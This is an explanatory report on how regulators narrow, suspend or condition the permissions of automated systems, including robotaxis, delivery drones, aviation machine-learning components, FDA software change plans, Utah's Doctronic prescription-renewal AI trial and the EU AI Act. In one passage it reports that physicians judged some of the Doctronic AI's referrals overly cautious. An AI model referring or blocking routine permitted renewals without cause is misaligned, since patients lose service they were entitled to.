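NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on roadworks and safety monitoring after deployment. Comments are open until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA also asked for views on the global technical regulation, a companion to Regulation 185 for countries outside the system of mutual recognition. Neither step would give NHTSA a permit that it could suspend.

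| Question | Britain, once Part 1 starts | European Union | United States, federal level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Secretary of State | The authority that granted the approval; others can act in their own territory | The manufacturer, or NHTSA after an investigation |
| On what evidence? | A breach, an infraction, a failed self-driving test, or suspicion of any of these | A serious risk, or an approval that breaks the rules | A defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk |
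| Can heavy rain be excluded? | Yes, by varying the authorisation | Yes, but by a revised approval, a correction or traffic law | Only as part of a remedy, or as a condition of an exemption |
| How fast? | At once if urgent | Rapidly for serious risks | Within days if the maker cooperates; otherwise often months |
| How can the company object? | Appeal to a tribunal | Remedies under national law | Present its case to NHTSA, then go to court |
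| What ends the measure? | The minister's decision or a successful appeal | Proof of effective action | A completed remedy |

### A new standard for every type in China

China is instead changing the standard that all vehicles must meet. Its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving, GB 44721:2026, appeared on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

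A standard like this can correct a weakness that many makers share, without a finding against any one company. If sensors across the industry worked poorly in heavy rain, a new test for all vehicle types would be fairer than separate restrictions. But makers need time to redesign their vehicles, so a standard that takes one or two years to apply can't deal with a robotaxi that is dangerous now.

### When one country restricts a car that others allow

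If Britain excluded heavy rain from the robotaxi's authorisation, the change would have no legal force in Spain or the United States. Officials there would have to find out about it before they could respond. Britain must record the change in a public register as soon as possible, but the register wouldn't necessarily include the test results behind it.

The British Act allows officials to use their investigation powers to help a foreign authority only if that authority has asked for the information, does similar work and is likely to find it useful. The recipient can't pass the information on without Britain's consent. These limits protect trade secrets, but a Spanish official who hasn't noticed the register entry won't know to ask. The minister can make regulations that allow wider disclosure, and could sensibly use that power to create a duty to warn other authorities of serious risks.

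The manufacturer is often the quicker source of this information. The TREAD Act, a US law from 2000, requires a manufacturer to tell NHTSA within five working days about a safety recall or similar campaign abroad if it sells the same or a substantially similar vehicle in the United States. The British restriction might trigger this duty if the manufacturer also warned its customers or changed its software. The European Union's 2022 regulation defines a reportable occurrence without specifying where it happens, so a crash in Britain may count too. A manufacturer could dispute that reading, but the Commission could settle the question by adding "in any country" to the definition.

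Countries have good reasons not to copy each other's restrictions automatically. If a robotaxi misread a road marking used only in Britain, a ban in Spain would achieve nothing. The cars may also run different software in each country. Heavy rain, however, affects lidar in much the same way in both. For faults in sensors, brakes or shared software, an authority could reasonably apply the same restriction provisionally and ask the maker to show why local roads are different.

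The same problem arises between American states. California's freeway order had no legal effect in Arizona, where Waymo voluntarily withdrew its cars from freeways. Warnings from Arizona can also reach California too slowly. If California officials knew about the Phoenix incidents in April 2026, they could have asked for evidence about freeway closures before the first failure on their own roads.

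## Changing permissions for drones, aircraft and medical AI

A robotaxi's permitted domain consists mostly of roads, speeds and weather. A delivery drone's is airspace above people who have not agreed to the flights, and a medical AI system's may be a list of drugs and the patients who take them. A certifying body can narrow, suspend and widen all of these permissions in much the same way. However, harm takes much longer to appear in some sectors than in others, and suspending a service can hurt people who rely on it for medicine.

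### Height, wind and the people below

In the European Union, most low-risk drone flights within the pilot's sight need no individual approval. Flights beyond the pilot's sight usually fall into the "specific" category of Regulation (EU) 2019/947, for which the operator normally needs an operational authorisation from its national aviation authority.

Operators usually assess the risk of such flights with a method called SORA. Its 2.5 edition, which the European aviation regulator EASA adopted in 2025, assigns a ground risk class based on the drone's size and speed and the population density below. These are the classes for a drone up to 1 metre across that flies at up to 25 metres per second:

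| People per square kilometre | Ground risk class |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 2 |
| 5 to 50 | 3 |
| 50 to 500 | 4 |
| 500 to 5,000 | 5 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 6 |
| More than 50,000 | 7 |

Each tenfold increase in density raises the class by one, and a higher class requires stronger evidence about the drone, its crew and their procedures. Measures that soften an impact, such as a parachute, can lower the class. The operator separately assesses the risk of hitting other aircraft.

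An authorisation might contain these conditions, in the notation used for the robotaxi's permit:

*P* = (height ≤ 120 m) ∧ (density < 500 per km²) ∧ (wind ≤ 10 m/s) ∧ (light = day)

A drone that fails higher up can land further away, so a common starting rule is to make the safety strip around the flight area at least as wide as the drone's flying height. A route flown at 120 metres then needs at least 120 metres of thinly populated ground on each side, and one flown at 60 metres needs half that. If a new housing estate appears beside the route, the authority may be able to lower the permitted height instead of closing the route.

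Population density is harder to check in flight than height. The operator generally takes it from a map, and a map based on where people live will show a park as empty even on the day of a festival. As with roadworks, the drone needs outside information, such as a list of public events.

National authorities can amend, limit, suspend or revoke an operational authorisation, and the operator must apply for an update before making a significant change. An operator that wants to fly in another member state must first get that country's authority to confirm that its safety measures suit the new location. European type approval for cars does not guarantee such a local check in advance.

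### American flights beyond the pilot's sight

In the United States, most commercial drones still need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The existing rules, known as Part 107, generally limit flights to 400 feet and require 3 miles of visibility. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can attach further conditions to a waiver.

A proposed set of rules, Part 108, would replace many of these individual decisions with standard approvals. The FAA sent the final version to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still under review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*), so the details below come from the 2025 proposal and may differ from the final text.

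Under the FAA's proposal, smaller, lower-risk operations would need an operating permit. Complex operations, larger aircraft and flights over people would need an operating certificate, according to NBAA (2025), a business aviation association. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists permit weight limits of 55 pounds for package delivery and 1,320 pounds for agriculture. The heavier limit makes sense over fields, where a falling drone is unlikely to hit anyone. Certificated operations would be grouped by population density, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*.

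Large drone delivery companies hold air carrier certificates. Under federal aviation law, the FAA can amend, suspend or revoke these certificates when safety and the public interest require it. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA. An appeal normally puts the order on hold, but an emergency order takes effect at once. The holder then has 48 hours to dispute that there is an emergency. The board must rule on that dispute within five days and on the whole case within 60 days.

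The operator may act before the regulator does, as Waymo did with its cars in May 2026. In January 2025, Amazon paused its drone deliveries in Texas and Arizona because dust could cause false altitude readings. Two of its drones had crashed in the rain at an Oregon test site the month before, but Amazon said the crashes were not the main reason for the pause. Bloomberg later reported that the lidar on both drones had misread the altitude, so the software registered them as landed and cut the power about 200 feet above the ground. A recent software update had made the lidar more prone to such errors in rain.

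Amazon resumed deliveries about two months later, after the FAA approved changes to the altitude system. Waymo needed no such approval to return to freeways in June 2026. An outside check lets someone other than the operator ask how well the new software performs in rain, though it does not guarantee that a fix will work.

### A separate domain for the learned component

Authorities around the world grounded all Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in March 2019, a drastic response to a fault in one automated function. In two crashes, a faulty sensor had caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The software used no machine learning, but the remedy was similar to a condition on an AI system. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 with changed software and new pilot training, and EASA followed in January 2021.

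EASA's work on machine learning could allow narrower restrictions. Its 2024 concept paper gives each machine-learning component its own operational design domain (ODD) and uses the term "operational domain" for the conditions that the whole AI-based system can handle. For example, an airliner might be able to land in cloud with radio guidance, while its camera-based runway detector works only in clear air. If the detector missed wet runways, the authority could exclude them from the detector's domain and still let the aircraft land on them using radio guidance. The German Aerospace Center used the same kind of split in its drone tests.

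A restriction of this kind works only if the rest of the aircraft doesn't depend on the excluded component. The pilots or the backup system must be able to take over in time, as run-time assurance also requires. The concept paper is guidance without legal force. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal for rules based on this work. The proposal is limited to AI that assists people or works alongside them, so it would not cover a fully autonomous air taxi.

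### Approving software changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical software before the manufacturer makes them. Normally a manufacturer needs a new FDA decision for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a law from December 2022, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, final since December 2024, recommends three parts:

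- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing the result and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

Suppose a tool finds collapsed lungs on X-rays from two makes of scanner. Its plan allows the manufacturer to add a third make after retraining if the lower 95% confidence bound on the tool's detection rate is still at least 90%. If the new version finds 470 of 500 collapsed lungs in the test images, or 94%, the lower bound is about 92% and the manufacturer can release it. If it finds 47 of 50, also 94%, the bound falls below 90% because the sample is smaller, and the manufacturer has to collect more images.

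A change plan can extend what the software handles, whereas the robotaxi rule only narrows the car's operating domain. A mistake in the plan could put a worse product into hospitals, so the test before each release matters more. The test should compare each version with the one the FDA first authorised, not only with the previous one. If it allowed each update to be 1 percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower detection from 94% to 84%.

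The changes must generally stay within the device's intended use, so a manufacturer could not use such a plan to turn the X-ray tool into a cancer detector. The FDA can also require the manufacturer to notify it if the device does not work as intended under the plan. California's robotaxi permits have no equivalent check on new driving software.

### Utah's list of drugs

Doctronic's AI system has handled prescription renewals in Utah since January 2026. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow this, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. An FDA spokesperson told Associated Press that the agency has not authorised any AI chatbots, so Doctronic operates under the state waiver without an FDA-authorised change plan.

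The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic's prescription-renewal AI. Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. It limits the AI mainly to a list of drugs for common conditions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, counts 192 of them, for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

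A request goes through five steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose.
3. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds records of dispensed drugs.
4. The AI asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and whether the drug is working.
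5. The AI approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

These steps serve as a runtime monitor that uses the patient's answers and the dispensing record instead of sensors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a dispensing record may lack, including recent laboratory results, blood pressure and new diagnoses. A patient whose kidneys are getting worse may not know it, so asking about new illnesses may not reveal that metformin, a diabetes drug, has become risky. The AI can't enforce a condition about kidney function without a recent test result.

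The state considered requiring access to patients' full health records, but instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share them or accept a free video appointment, and record the reasons if they decline. The memorandum notes that 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and that pharmacists and telehealth doctors also often renew prescriptions without full records. But it acknowledges that missing history matters most in chronic disease, which is what the trial covers.

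### Moving from one phase to the next

Human review decreases as the trial progresses:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Approvals, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Requests by patients and pharmacists for a human review |
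| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction and speed |

The agreement names these measures but sets no pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that the AI must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it moves on. Utah's second renewal trial, with the company Legion, has clearer conditions. Legion's AI, which renews only psychiatric drugs, must agree with physicians in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

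Legion's first threshold allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would still pass about 13% of the time, so the second threshold is a useful further check. But agreement is only a proxy for safety, because a physician who sees the same incomplete record as the AI can agree with it when both are wrong.

Physicians would be slow to find rare mistakes in Phase 3. Suppose the AI handles 2,000 renewals a month and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. If physicians review a random 5% of renewals, they will find a dangerous one about every ten months, and the AI will issue about 20 in that time. They would find such errors sooner, with the same amount of work, by reviewing more renewals of riskier drugs and fewer of vitamins.

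The state or the company can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. If Doctronic breaches its obligations and can't produce an adequate plan to fix the breach, the agreement becomes void and the state can enforce the usual laws again. Officials can also modify or cancel the trial if it misses its safety benchmarks. The pass marks for those benchmarks are unpublished, so neither the company nor its patients can predict when that would happen.

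Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for an immediate suspension in April 2026. The officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That reason was reasonable in phase 1, but it will no longer apply when physicians review prescriptions after they are issued.

### Results and the first restriction

The trial was still in phase 1 about seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It reports results for the first five months as percentages. Applied to 1,000 requests, they would look like this:

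| Outcome | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| – first physician wanted more information | 65 |
| – neither physician found renewal appropriate | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a physician | 280 |
| – physician thought this overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. The second physician reviewed cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer test would also send a sample of approved cases to a second physician. Even 97% would be below the threshold for Legion, although Legion's drug list is much narrower and the two trials may count agreement differently.

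The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. The state has since started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation to the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

After three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Physicians were reviewing the AI's work, so this record doesn't show what the AI would have done alone. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but officials judged that its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

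The state has already narrowed the permission. In May 2026, after criticism from members of the medical and pharmacy boards, it proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and any others in its class. For two blood thinners and an antiplatelet drug, it proposed screening questions about bleeding before every refill, up-to-date laboratory results and regular physician visits. It also proposed limits on steroids and a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic. The slides confirm that one drug, presumably flecainide, has come off the list and that the state clarified the process for certain others.

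Like a freeway ban, these changes are restrictions, and they are closely matched to risk: most patients can go on using the service, while those on riskier drugs get more checks. The changes also expose a weakness in the original list of drugs. According to the memorandum, the list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet the state now wants laboratory results for at least four drugs that were on it.

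Software changes remain a gap, because the agreement counts patients towards each phase without restarting the count when the software changes. Doctronic's co-chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after the physicians commented that it was overcautious. A tuned version could therefore enter phase 2 on evidence from a more cautious one. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the Stanford professor Michelle Mello warned of such "scope creep" in the JAMA commentary. A change plan like the FDA's would help by stating in advance which adjustments need a new review.

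The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026, unless the state granted the one extension the agreement allows, of up to a year. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by 9 October Utah had four such trials, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. The slides mention about 40 further proposals.

### Article 44 of the EU AI Act

Notified bodies are independent organisations that governments authorise to assess and certify products, including AI systems. Under Article 44 of the European Union's AI Act, if a notified body finds that a system it certified no longer meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline it sets. The response must be proportionate, the body must give reasons, and the provider must be able to appeal. Certificates expire after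 at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the body must reassess the system before renewing one.

Article 44 applies mainly to some biometric systems and to AI in products that already need outside certification, including many medical devices. Cars, aircraft and many drones remain under their own approval laws, so the article would not apply to a robotaxi. For most other high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider assesses its own system and no notified body issues a certificate.

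The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the requirements it enforces take effect later. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission has separately proposed to exempt medical devices from most of these requirements.

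The medical device regulation already gives notified bodies in Europe almost the same powers, so patients there do not have to wait until 2028. It also lets notified bodies limit a device's intended purpose to certain groups of patients. If the X-ray tool missed collapsed lungs in children, the notified body could restrict it to adults.

The AI Act has a provision similar to the FDA's change plans. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider specified in advance and that the first assessment covered do not count as substantial.

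### How quickly harm becomes visible

| System | When harm usually appears | Who is likely to notice | What users lose if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Seconds | Passengers, other road users, police | A ride, usually with alternatives |
| Delivery drone | Seconds for a crash; a near miss may pass unseen | People below, other pilots | A fast delivery, sometimes of medical supplies |
| Diagnostic software | Days to years | The treating doctor, if the disease progresses | Help in reading scans |
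| Prescription renewal | Days to years | The patient, a pharmacist or another doctor | A way to get medicine |

A wrong dose can be harder to notice than a car in a closed lane, because the patient may feel well. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". Any resulting harm can also look like the illness itself. Suppose 10,000 patients with an irregular heartbeat would normally have 200 strokes a year, and poor renewals add 20. Chance alone moves the yearly total by about 14 in either direction, so 220 strokes would not stand out.

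A certifying body for medical AI can't rely on incident reports as a road regulator can. It needs to check decisions before harm appears, for example by comparing prescription renewals with later laboratory results or following up patients whose regular doctor has since changed the prescription. It also needs to compare these patients with similar patients who renewed in the usual way, because people who choose an AI service may be healthier or sicker than average.

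Stopping a medical service can leave patients without medicine. If 9,000 patients receive 90-day supplies on evenly spread dates, about 100 of them will run out each day after the service closes. Utah lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of many medicines, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, which would give most patients time to find a doctor. The termination clause in Doctronic's agreement does not provide a transition period.

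The state could also send the trial back to phase 1, so that a physician approves every renewal again. This would add a human check without ending the service, like putting a test driver in a robotaxi, but Doctronic would need enough physicians available. At three minutes a case, 1,000 renewals a day would take 50 hours of physicians' time.
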